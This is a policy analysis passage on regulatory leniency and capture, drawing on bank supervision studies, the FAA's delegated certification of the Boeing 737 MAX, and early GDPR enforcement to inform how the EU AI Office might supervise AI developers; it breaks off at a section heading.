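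Concern for the local economy contributed most to the gap between federal and state ratings. The gap widened by about 50% when state unemployment was one standard deviation higher, and by about 20% with a similar fall in house price growth. State supervisors may have understood the banks' condition but hesitated to act because a tough rating could cause local people to lose jobs or loans.

Some supervisors also seem to have lacked knowledge. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard, though the statistical evidence for both effects is weak. The number of examiners per bank and the size of the budget made no systematic difference. This suggests that a new regulator's headcount is a poor measure of whether it can stand up to the companies it supervises.

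The evidence did not support corruption as an explanation for leniency. A state's record of convicting corrupt officials did not predict how lenient its bank supervisors were, nor did its ranking for laws on public integrity. Supervisors were noticeably more lenient towards larger banks, but these banks also pay higher fees to state supervisors, employ more people, and are harder to understand, any of which could explain this.

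This study is better evidence about divided loyalties than about friendship. It did not measure how often examiners met bankers or how well they knew them, and most of the banks were small and in good health at the previous examination. The state officials sympathized with their local economy, which they could have done without meeting a banker. Similarly, European officials who worry that the continent is falling behind in AI might be lenient with a European developer whether or not they had spent a year in dialogue with it.

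### Officials who leave for banks

Another fear is that officials go easy on companies they hope to work for. PBS reported that Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC during the financial crisis, called for a lifetime ban on regulators joining institutions they had regulated. Makkai and Braithwaite's nursing-home study found little sign that such hopes affected enforcement, but those inspectors could not expect salaries as high as bankers earn.

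Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for American banking regulators. They used them to compare two theories:

- In the "quid pro quo" theory, officials earn future jobs by being lenient. Fewer of them should therefore move to the private sector when enforcement is strict.
- In the "regulatory schooling" theory, officials become valuable by learning complicated rules. More people should then join the regulator when enforcement is strict, and more should also leave to sell what they have learned.

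The researchers measured strictness by the most severe formal actions, such as cease-and-desist orders. In states and years with more of these actions, more people joined the regulators and more left, though the increase in departures was much smaller. This fits the schooling theory better. *Inconsistent Regulators*, which has three of the same authors, similarly found that state supervisors were stricter where more examiners went on to jobs in finance.

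These results are evidence against a direct exchange of leniency for jobs, but they do not rule out subtler favours. Lucca and colleagues call their own test "admittedly naïve to some extent", because it compares whole agencies and cannot show what any particular official did. Banks under pressure may hire more former regulators, including the lenient ones. A 1986 study of the American broadcasting and telecommunications regulator found some evidence of favours, as commissioners who later joined the industry voted in its favour more often in their final year.

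If the schooling theory is right, officials may favour needlessly complicated rules. An AI regulator could create a market for its own staff by asking for documents that only former officials know how to write.

Losing staff may be a bigger problem than corruption. About 88% of people who joined a banking regulator in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who joined two decades later. Better-educated staff left sooner, and departures rose during booms, when banks may have been taking risks that only became apparent later. AI companies are growing fast and pay very well, so the AI Office could easily lose the officials who learned most from its dialogues.

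### More attention, less risk

Hirtle and colleagues tested the effect of contact more directly by asking whether banks that get more of their supervisors' time take more or less risk. Supervisors spend more time on large and troubled banks, so the researchers needed a reason for extra attention that was unrelated to the bank's condition.

The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies, the firms that own banks, through twelve regional Reserve Banks whose districts date from 1913. Banking has since moved around the country, so a company that ranks near the top in one district would rank much lower in another. At the end of 2014, the largest company in the St Louis district had assets of $26 billion, while the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion.

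Each Reserve Bank concentrates on the largest companies in its district. In records of examiners' hours from 2006 to 2014, roughly the top five in each district received more than twice the hours that their size, complexity and risk would predict. The researchers matched these companies with similar ones in other districts that ranked lower there.

The companies that got more attention were safer. Their share of loans in serious arrears was roughly 15% to 25% lower, and their earnings were steadier. The researchers estimate that 20% more supervisory hours was associated with a 9% to 10% fall in the volatility of earnings. That fall made a company safer by about as much as 1.5 to 2 percentage points of extra capital would have. The companies were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

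Hirtle and colleagues' results suggest that close contact does not generally make supervisors too soft. If it did, the companies that saw supervisors most should have become riskier, but they appear to have become less risky. The researchers had considered in advance that contact might lead to leniency, since a bank may gain influence over its supervisors. They also cite two studies in which banks became riskier and less profitable after a nearby supervisory office closed.

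The result still does not show that friendly meetings alone reduce risk. The supervision hours included examinations, and the officials could escalate. The researchers could not observe the quality of supervision or tell which activities made the difference. The comparison also left out the very largest companies because they had no close match. These banks have the most political influence, and the leading AI developers probably resemble them more than a bank that is large only by St Louis standards.

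### What happened when a lenient supervisor disappeared

The OTS, which Countrywide had moved to, also supervised Washington Mutual, whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. A congressional investigation blamed the failure largely on delays caused by inconsistent oversight by the OTS and the FDIC. The OTS was funded by fees from the companies it supervised, and Washington Mutual alone provided more than a tenth of its income. Congress abolished the agency in 2011 and divided its banks among stricter supervisors.

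Granja and Leuz (2024), in *The death of a regulator*, compared these banks with banks whose supervisor did not change, and confirmed that supervision had become stricter. The former OTS banks increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10%, although a strict supervisor might be expected to reduce lending by making banks recognise losses. The increase was concentrated among banks with plenty of capital. Granja and Leuz suggest that the new supervisors made banks correct weaknesses in their management and lending practices.

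This weakens a common excuse for leniency, that strictness must hold an industry back. But it does not show that closeness to its banks made the old supervisor, the OTS, lenient. The OTS also needed the banks' fees, and a bank could leave for another regulator. An AI provider cannot choose a different supervisor for its general-purpose models in the EU, although it can threaten to delay or withhold them there.

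### Did supervisors lack knowledge or the will to act?

Statistical studies measure average leniency but seldom show what officials were thinking. Official inquiries into bank supervision give more detail, but they are written in hindsight, usually after a disaster.

Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, relied heavily on short-term borrowing from financial markets. When those markets froze in 2007, it suffered the first run on a British bank in well over a century. Its regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), published an internal audit of its supervision of the bank in 2008. The audit found that supervisors had engaged too little with the bank and had not followed up on the weaknesses in its business model. It also found that managers had not checked the supervisors' work properly and that too few people were supervising the bank.

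In 2006 the FSA decided that Northern Rock could wait three years for its next full assessment, and it set the bank no programme for reducing its risks. Three successive heads of department were responsible for the bank in less than three years.

The FSA mainly lacked understanding of the bank's risks. It had much of the relevant information, including the bank's dependence on market funding, which was no secret, but it did not work out what would happen if that funding stopped. The political climate favoured light regulation, which may explain why nobody looked harder. Officials could hardly have grown too fond of the bank, because they saw too little of it. The changes of management also show a drawback of staff rotation.

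Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised some of the world's largest banks, with teams stationed at the banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to find out why it had not done more. Beim interviewed about two dozen people, mostly New York Fed staff, for a report not intended for publication.

Beim described a culture in which examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors, and in which layers of review and a search for consensus diluted their findings. Some staff thought supervisors had deferred too much to banks, which made them slower to look for problems and less forceful in following up. Officials who managed the relationship with a bank could act as gatekeepers and protect it from colleagues' criticism. One interviewee said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set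 in."

The report on the New York Fed is the best evidence that closeness itself can cause leniency. The leniency it describes was a matter of willingness to act, since examiners could see a problem and still fail to get a strong finding past their own institution. But the report relies on a small number of interviews in which people explained a catastrophe after it happened. It did not compare decisions by officials who were close to a bank with decisions by others on the same facts. Part of the trouble also lay inside the New York Fed, where examiners may have been timid more because they feared their bosses than because they liked the bankers.

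The gatekeepers are another reason to include people outside the relationship in decisions. Since 2012 a committee of senior officials from across the Federal Reserve System has coordinated the supervision of the largest banks. An AI regulator could do the same on a small scale by having a second team review any decision to close a matter without action.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. It had put much of its money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Seven weeks after the failure, a Federal Reserve review led by Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, found that the bank had failed with 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had.

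Supervisors did not at first fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, they noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk, but they did not issue a finding on the subject until November 2022.

Later, the supervisors knew enough to act but moved too slowly. They issued six findings on liquidity in late 2021 and downgraded the bank's management in the summer of 2022. They then spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, which is only an informal step, and the bank failed before they could deliver it.

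In the review, staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks, to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion, and to show that they had followed due process. The review did not attribute the delay to friendship with the bankers. Barr blamed a change in policy under his predecessor, Randal Quarles, who rejected the charge. Barr had been in office for about eight months when the bank failed, so he had a stake in where the blame fell. Even so, the dates show that a regulator can have frequent contact, detailed findings and ample legal powers, and still not escalate in time.

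Silicon Valley Bank is the most worrying precedent for the AI Office. Officials could learn through dialogue where a provider's safety measures fall short and still achieve little if each further step takes months of drafting and approval. Banks can grow dangerous in a year or two, and a developer may release several new models in that time. Officials could shorten the delay by deciding in advance how long a company has to fix a known problem and which formal step follows if it does not.

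### The United States raises the bar for criticism

Since 2025, American regulators have made it harder for supervisors to issue and escalate findings. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) released new principles for its examiners, intended to concentrate their work on material financial risks and reduce the effort spent on procedures and paperwork. Michelle Bowman, who had succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, said the approach was "not about narrowing our focus" but about sharpening it.

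*Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), an April memo to Federal Reserve staff, took this further. To issue a finding on safety grounds, examiners must now determine that a weakness has significantly harmed a bank's finances, or would create "a significant probability of significant harm" if the bank did not fix it in time. For an enforcement action over an unsafe practice, the memo replaces "significant" with "abnormal", which it defines as substantially higher. Examiners can respond to lesser problems only with nonbinding observations.

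The memo also changes how supervisors close a finding. They should generally rely on the bank's internal auditors to confirm that the bank has fixed the problem, unless those auditors are ineffective or have not checked. They should close the finding without waiting to see whether the fix lasts, and issue a new one if it fails. Under the memo, supervisors should also stop comparing groups of large banks on the same issue unless a senior official decides that the benefits outweigh the costs. Banks may report examiners who break the principles. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concludes in *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) that the changes favour the banks on balance.

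The FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, have moved in the same direction. In August 2026 they completed a joint rule that directs examiners towards material financial risks and limits how far back they look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). It took effect on 2 November. Gayed (2026) wrote in an investor newsletter that the FDIC was also closing most of its existing criticisms (*Most Open Bank Exam Criticisms Are Going Away. Small Banks Win*). A separate change could let up to 188 more community banks go 18 months between examinations (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*).

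Supporters of the new approach can point to Silicon Valley Bank, whose supervisors had 31 open findings but were late to issue one on the interest-rate risk that helped destroy the bank. Fewer, more important findings might have focused everyone's attention. But the Federal Reserve's own review described staff who already felt they needed too much evidence before acting, and the new thresholds require more. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap the limits, warning that they could obstruct oversight of risks from AI.

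A threshold that requires both high probability and serious harm is especially ill-suited to rare disasters. Suppose one weakness creates a 2% chance that a bank will lose $50 billion, and another creates a 50% chance that it will lose $200 million. The expected loss is $1 billion in the first case and $100 million in the second. An examiner might still find it easier to justify acting on the second, because 50% is clearly a significant probability. The AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk are partly about unlikely but very serious harm, so a similar threshold at the AI Office would discourage officials from acting on the risks that could do the most damage.

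One of the American changes could be useful in a dialogue period. If a bank finds a weakness itself and promptly starts a reasonable fix, supervisors will normally make a non-binding observation instead of issuing a formal finding. Like the Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, this rewards candour without granting a general amnesty. Under the new principles, however, supervisors will do less of their own checking that the weakness has been fixed.

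It is too early to measure how the changes affect risk, and a few quiet years would not be enough to tell. Hirtle and colleagues found that closer supervision reduced risk most during downturns, so the harm from less demanding supervision could stay hidden until the next downturn.

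## Who ends up with the expertise? Evidence from aircraft certification

Unlike bank supervisors, who often had the facts they needed but acted too late, aircraft regulators can lack the facts, because only the manufacturer's engineers know every part of a new design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves civil aircraft in the United States, deals with this by meeting manufacturers early and letting some of their employees approve parts of the design on its behalf.

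The FAA was in close contact with Boeing over the 737 MAX for five years, but FAA engineers did not fully understand a piece of flight-control software that contributed to two crashes. The crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

### How the FAA certifies a design

Before airlines can fly a new model, the FAA must issue a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets its safety regulations. According to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), by a panel that reviewed certification after the crashes, the process typically takes five to eight years. The company briefs officials on the design before it applies, especially on anything new. The two sides then agree on which regulations apply and on a certification plan, which lists the inspections and tests that will show compliance. FAA pilots fly the aircraft to check the company's data, and a final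 board confirms that the plan is complete.

Officials write an issue paper when a technical question has no settled answer, for example because the regulations did not foresee a design feature. The paper records the FAA's position, the company's position and how they resolved the question. One for the 737 MAX set out how Boeing would guard against errors in developing its systems. Officials who join a project later can check these papers, but the papers cover only questions that someone recognised.

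For each part of the plan, the FAA decides whether its own staff or a delegate will judge whether the design complies. Since 2009, Boeing has held an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which a unit of its own employees makes many of these decisions for the government. Boeing pays the employees, and the FAA supervises the unit, which had 1,399 members in early 2020. The FAA must make some decisions itself, such as granting exemptions or setting special conditions for unusual features.

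The FAA is supposed to keep the riskiest work for itself, but it judges risk largely from what the company tells it early in the project. The company's description of a system therefore helps determine whether anyone outside the company studies that system closely.

### The case for delegation

The FAA could not do all this work with its own staff. When the Special Committee reported, about 1,340 people worked in the agency's certification service, compared with about 7,500 private-sector delegates. The committee argued that hiring more officials would not close the gap in knowledge, because engineers who leave industry for a regulator gradually lose touch with the latest technology. Delegation lets the FAA use people who work on the aircraft every day, while its own staff concentrate on new or dangerous features. Canada and the European Union also delegate some certification work.

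Supporters can also point to an excellent safety record. The Special Committee reports that deaths on American airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal year 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. Several major crashes happened in fiscal 1996, so the comparison exaggerates the trend, but flying did become much safer while the FAA was expanding delegation. Aircraft technology, pilot training and the analysis of safety data also improved over the period, so the record cannot show how much delegation contributed.

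In 2011, before the crashes, the Transportation Department's inspector general warned that the FAA had less say under the ODA system in who acted on its behalf (DOT OIG, 2011). Only three of the five FAA offices that the inspector general's auditors visited checked candidates' past performance in the agency's database. A joint report by government and industry nevertheless recommended in 2012 that the FAA expand the programme (DOT OIG, 2015). In October 2018, the month of the first crash, Congress passed a law directing the FAA to work towards "full utilization" of delegation.

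### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

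Boeing applied in January 2012 to amend the existing 737 certificate, so the FAA would examine only what had changed and what the changes affected. That year, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, published in September 2020, says that Boeing had no duty to share the result. Four of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about it, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

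At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system called speed trim. According to the minutes, if they presented it as new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's delegated representatives agreed with the plan. Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid extra training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed time in a simulator.

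DOT OIG (2020) compiled a timeline of the 737 MAX's certification. According to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*, MCAS was "not an area of emphasis" for the FAA because Boeing had presented it as a modification of speed trim. Officials concentrated on features they considered riskier, such as the engines and landing gear (The Nation Thailand, *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*).

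Boeing had designed MCAS for certain high-speed manoeuvres, but in March 2016 its managers approved a version that also worked at low speed. Each activation could now move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, up from 0.6 degrees in the original design. Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. The House investigators could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

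Only some people at the FAA learned of the change. The table draws on the House investigation and The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS in original 737*.

| Who | Knew that MCAS had become stronger? | Role in the certification |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's programme managers | Yes | Approved the redesign |
| FAA test pilots | Yes | Flew the aircraft in the final months |
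| FAA engineer reviewing the safety assessment | No | Recommended leaving the system's final approval to Boeing |
| FAA official responsible for the manual | No | Agreed to remove MCAS from it |

Boeing revised its hazard assessment after the redesign and concluded that the aircraft could become uncontrollable if a pilot took more than ten seconds to react. It did not submit the revised assessment to the FAA, or an earlier analysis that found a failed sensor could be catastrophic but judged such a failure extremely unlikely.

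Meanwhile, the FAA was handing over more of the work. In late 2013 it had delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing. Three years later it had delegated 79 of 91, and by the time it certified the aircraft in March 2017 it had delegated all 91. The Special Committee, which gives slightly different counts, regards this as normal. In its account, the FAA kept responsibility for the flight-control system for several years and delegated the final approval once officials were comfortable with the design.

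That defence shows how a long dialogue can mislead officials. They grew more confident as they became familiar with the project, but the engineer who recommended delegating the final approval was familiar with an older version of MCAS. The FAA first studied the software in detail in January 2019, more than two months after the first crash. Several of its certification engineers said no one had fully explained to them how it worked until then.

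The FAA also did not immediately take firm action once it knew more about the risk. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), the FAA estimated that the MAX might crash 15 more times if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The agency let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash happened before the software was ready.

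### Ignorance, concealment or capture?

The most technical review of the certification came from the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team of 28 specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, under an independent chairman. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), states that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the FAA is sufficiently involved and provides enough oversight. It found that in this case the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and was too little involved to assess independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate.

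JATR traced part of the problem to staffing. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had to both certify aircraft and supervise Boeing's delegates, and some of its engineers had limited experience with important technology on the MAX. The FAA also employed very few specialists in how pilots interact with automated systems. An agency that delegates work because its own staff cannot do it has nobody to check the result. JATR recommended that the FAA have enough experienced engineers that a shortage never determines which work it delegates.

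The FAA's job was harder because Boeing had not updated some of its documents as MCAS changed and submitted none that evaluated the software as a complete system. As in Wagner's account of information capture, officials could have many documents and still miss the important point. JATR also asked whether the ODA process had become so bureaucratic that it stifled communication. If the FAA's engineers have to go through Boeing's delegates to reach the people designing a system, delegation reduces the dialogue meant to inform the FAA.

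The House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff went further in the report they wrote for the committee, calling the outcome "regulatory capture". That label does not fit the evidence on MCAS itself well, because Carpenter and Moss's test requires an industry to steer a regulator's decisions, whereas Boeing mainly withheld information that could have led officials to decide differently. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements, although a jury acquitted one of them of fraud the following year.

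Capture is a more plausible description of other cases in the report. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, for instance over lightning protection on the 787. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43% of those who replied thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49% believed it would not address safety concerns. Like the examiners at the New York Fed, these specialists may have had knowledge that their institution did not use. However, the survey measured opinions, and managers may have had sound reasons for some of their decisions.

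The Special Committee was much less critical of the same certification. It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, and it warned against dismantling the system of delegation. The Transportation Secretary had asked the committee's five experts to review that process without assigning fault, and they did not conduct a technical evaluation of the aircraft. Senator Maria Cantwell objected that their work "falls short", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell to Chao* (2020). The inspector general, though more critical than the committee, also concluded that both sides had followed the process, but found that it still led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, in DOT OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*.

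### Delegates who knew and did not tell

Some of the Boeing delegates who represented the FAA had identified the danger. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight, a delegate raised concerns about the effects of faulty readings and whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing colleagues discounted the concerns, and the delegate did not report them to the FAA. The House investigators accept that not reporting such concerns did not always break the rules.

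In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the delegates who replied said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. An engineer who told the Senate Commerce Committee about similar conflicts had to test engines for the FAA while also preparing them to pass. Delegates like these may have all the expertise the regulator lacks, but they depend on the company for their salaries and promotions.

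The company's knowledge was also less complete than supporters of delegation assume. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told House investigators that when he approved the stronger version of MCAS he did not know it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He had not heard about the ten-second simulator result either. When a regulator asks a company's senior managers how a system works, they may sincerely give a wrong answer.

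### What Congress changed

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires manufacturers of large airliners to give the FAA safety-critical information about their designs, including any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and to report later changes. For critical design features, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates the decision on whether the design complies.

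The Act also gives the FAA more control over the delegates. The agency approves each new member of a manufacturer's ODA unit and assigns its own specialists to advise them. Delegates can speak directly to FAA staff, and a company supervisor who interferes with their work for the agency breaks the law.

These rules address the main failures on the MAX, but pressure on delegates is hard to eliminate by law. Stars and Stripes (August 2021) reported that the FAA had told Boeing in a letter that the company's culture appeared to "hamper" unit members in communicating openly with the agency. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act found that Boeing had reorganised the unit's management but that members could still face retaliation, according to AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*.

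The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations that DOT OIG made in 2021, but two were still open in June 2026. One calls for changing the rule on modified aircraft so that it deals properly with new technology in old designs.

### From penalties to cooperative correction

In June 2015, the FAA also changed how it treats companies and pilots that break its rules in everyday operations. Inspectors now normally respond to an unintentional breach with a "compliance action", such as advice, training or an agreed change of procedure. They reserve penalties for people who act intentionally or recklessly, or who refuse to cooperate. The FAA hoped that people would disclose problems more openly if they did not expect punishment.

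This FAA policy makes it possible to study early leniency separately from delegation, because the agency's own inspectors still judge whether a problem exists and whether the company has fixed it. The FAA kept all its powers when it adopted the policy, which resembles the lower part of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the policy in 2020. It found that the FAA had taken fewer enforcement actions since the change, but that no single office oversaw the policy and the FAA had not evaluated whether it improved safety or openness. The drop could mean that companies were correcting problems sooner or that inspectors were tolerating them.

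The inspector general's audits of three airlines suggest that the FAA tolerated some safety lapses. At Allegiant, FAA inspectors did not consistently document the risks behind 36 in-flight engine shutdowns. Southwest made more than 150,000 flights on second-hand aircraft that it had not shown to meet American standards, and the FAA accepted its argument that the risk was low. In 171 of the 185 maintenance breaches that auditors sampled at American Airlines (92%), FAA staff had accepted an explanation from the airline that did not identify the real cause.

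The auditors chose these airlines partly because of existing concerns, so their results do not measure the policy's average effect. The problems also did not lead to a series of crashes. But the American Airlines figure should concern any regulator that relies on cooperative correction. The inspectors discussed every breach with the airline, but in most cases they received only the airline's account of the problem and gained no better understanding of their own.

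### Why incident reporting works differently

Aviation has another way of trading leniency for information, and people in the industry widely credit it with improving safety. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain and warned their company, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the programme in 1976.

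Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send confidential reports to NASA. Its analysts remove the names and look for hazards that others should know about. The FAA does not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. A pilot who reports an unintentional breach within ten days can usually avoid a suspension or fine, though the FAA may still record the violation if it learns of the breach from another source.

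Many airlines also have their own reporting programmes, in which a committee from the company, the FAA and usually the employees' union reviews each report. This arrangement is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism. The union has a reason to protect the employee, but it also has a reason to care about safety because its members fly on the aircraft.

These schemes offer narrower protection than a grace period. They protect individuals who describe their own mistakes, but do not allow the airline to leave the hazard in place. The information also comes from thousands of people who have little reason to coordinate their stories, whereas in a technical compliance dialogue the regulator normally receives one account that the company's lawyers and managers have approved.

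Nobody can say exactly how many accidents the reports have prevented, because so much else improved at the same time. Collecting them also doesn't guarantee that officials will act. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators soon found 85 close encounters between helicopters and airliners there in data from roughly the previous three years. The FAA had access to the data but had not acted on the pattern.

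### Boeing since the door-plug accident

On 5 January 2024, a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland. No one was seriously injured. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to allow a repair and put it back without four bolts, and they left no record of the work. The failure was in manufacturing, which the FAA oversees separately from design.

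From 2021 to 2023 the FAA carried out more than the minimum number of audits at Boeing's 737 and 787 plants and suppliers, according to Anchorage Daily News' *FAA's failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024). But the inspector general found that the agency did not use data to decide where to look, as AIN's *DOT IG* (2024) reports. DOT OIG (2024) adds that the FAA's compliance system could not track whether Boeing met its milestones or show whether Boeing was repeating earlier breaches. Cooperative correction depends on noticing repeat breaches, and nine years after adopting this approach the FAA still could not reliably notice them at its most important manufacturer.

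In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers. It listed the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing cause.

After the accident, the FAA limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month and put more inspectors in the factories. On 12 September 2025 it proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for hundreds of breaches between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a delegate to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, although the delegate had found that the aircraft did not comply. The proposed fine was about 0.005% of Boeing's 2024 revenue. The AI Act's 3% cap would allow a fine of about $2 billion for a company with the same revenue.

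Two weeks later, the FAA gave back some of Boeing's delegated authority. The Senate Commerce Committee notes that the agency had earlier stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft because of quality problems. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. The agency said this would free its inspectors to watch more of the production process. In October it raised the production limit to 42 a month.

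The FAA may have been right that quality had improved, but outsiders had little evidence to check this. A year earlier, DOT OIG had found that the agency had no criteria for deciding when to return delegated authority. The alternating weeks offer a way to test the decision. Who examines each aircraft depends largely on the calendar, as it did for the American banks that alternated between state and federal supervisors. If airlines found more defects in aircraft from Boeing's weeks than from the FAA's, that would be good evidence that the company's delegates were more lenient. The FAA could publish the comparison without revealing trade secrets.

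### When dialogue builds expertise

The FAA eventually understood MCAS. It grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, and by August 2020 more than 40 of its engineers, inspectors, pilots and other staff had spent over 60,000 hours on the review, about 30 years of work for one person. The agency could therefore build the expertise it needed when it assigned enough people to one problem and had them do much of the analysis themselves.

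Boeing also had a strong reason to explain the software fully, because it could not deliver the aircraft until officials were satisfied. The AI Office has less leverage of this kind, since providers do not need its approval to release a model. Even in the MAX review, the FAA was not fully independent of the company. Senate Commerce Committee investigators concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

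During the original certification, the FAA's test pilots flew the aircraft and knew that MCAS had become stronger, while the FAA engineer reviewing the safety assessment relied on documents from Boeing. Officials probably learn more by running a test than by reading about one, but they then have to tell their colleagues what they learned, which the pilots' side of the agency did not do effectively.

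Delegation is least risky when officials could do the work themselves but choose to spend their time elsewhere, because they can then repeat a sample of it and recognise a bad answer. With a new technology, a regulator will be tempted to delegate whatever it understands least. If it has to rely on the company for such a task, it can at least have a staff member work alongside the company's engineers and keep that person on the subject afterwards.

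Choosing what to examine is harder, because the regulator depends on the company's description of the risks. Suppose an agency can study 10 of 90 certification plans closely, and one plan contains a serious hazard. If the company describes the risks honestly, the agency will find the hazard by picking the 10 riskiest plans. If the company describes the dangerous plan as routine, the agency will miss it that way. Picking eight plans by risk and two at random from the other 82 would catch it only about 2.4% of the time. To deter the deception, the penalty would then have to be at least 41 times what the company gained.

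Random checks alone are therefore a weak remedy, and the regulator needs sources of information besides the company's official account. On the MAX, the best source would have been the delegates who worried about the single sensor in 2015 and 2016. NASA's reporting system let pilots describe hazards without going through their employer or admitting mistakes to the agency that licensed them. Company engineers need a similar channel to the regulator, with protection against retaliation, and the regulator needs staff who can understand what they report.

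## Does early tolerance last? Evidence from data protection authorities

The EU's main law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 25 May 2018, long enough to show what follows a regulator's early tolerance. It allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities in Ireland, France and the United Kingdom started with almost the same rules, and all three had to deal early on with companies that use personal data to target advertising. France ended its tolerance on a published date, regulators from other countries forced Ireland to end its tolerance, and the United Kingdom never clearly ended its own.

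### The run-up to May 2018

The GDPR entered into force in May 2016 but did not apply for another two years. Companies' duties under it began on the same day as authorities' power to enforce it, so this was not strictly a dialogue period. In its final decision on Facebook, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2022) noted that an older directive already required companies to have a lawful basis for using personal data, although they had not had to explain in detail which one they relied on. Companies therefore had longer to prepare than AI providers did, and for a more familiar law.

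Elizabeth Denham, then the UK's Information Commissioner, wrote that there would be no grace period because organisations had already had two years to prepare. She also called it scaremongering to suggest that her office would make early examples of companies for minor breaches. Austria's parliament instructed the country's data protection authority by law to respond to first breaches mainly with warnings.

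The French authority, the CNIL, promised to keep enforcing established principles strictly. It said its checks on new duties, such as letting people move their data to another service, would not normally lead to sanctions in the first months if the organisation cooperated in good faith.

In January 2019 the CNIL fined Google €50 million for failing to inform users properly and to obtain valid consent for personalised advertising. The fine did not break the CNIL's promise, because both requirements were established principles. One of the complaints behind the case came from noyb, an Austrian campaign group led by the lawyer Max Schrems, which filed it on the day the GDPR began to apply. That day it also filed complaints against Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which the Irish regulator ended up handling.

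### Ten meetings with Facebook

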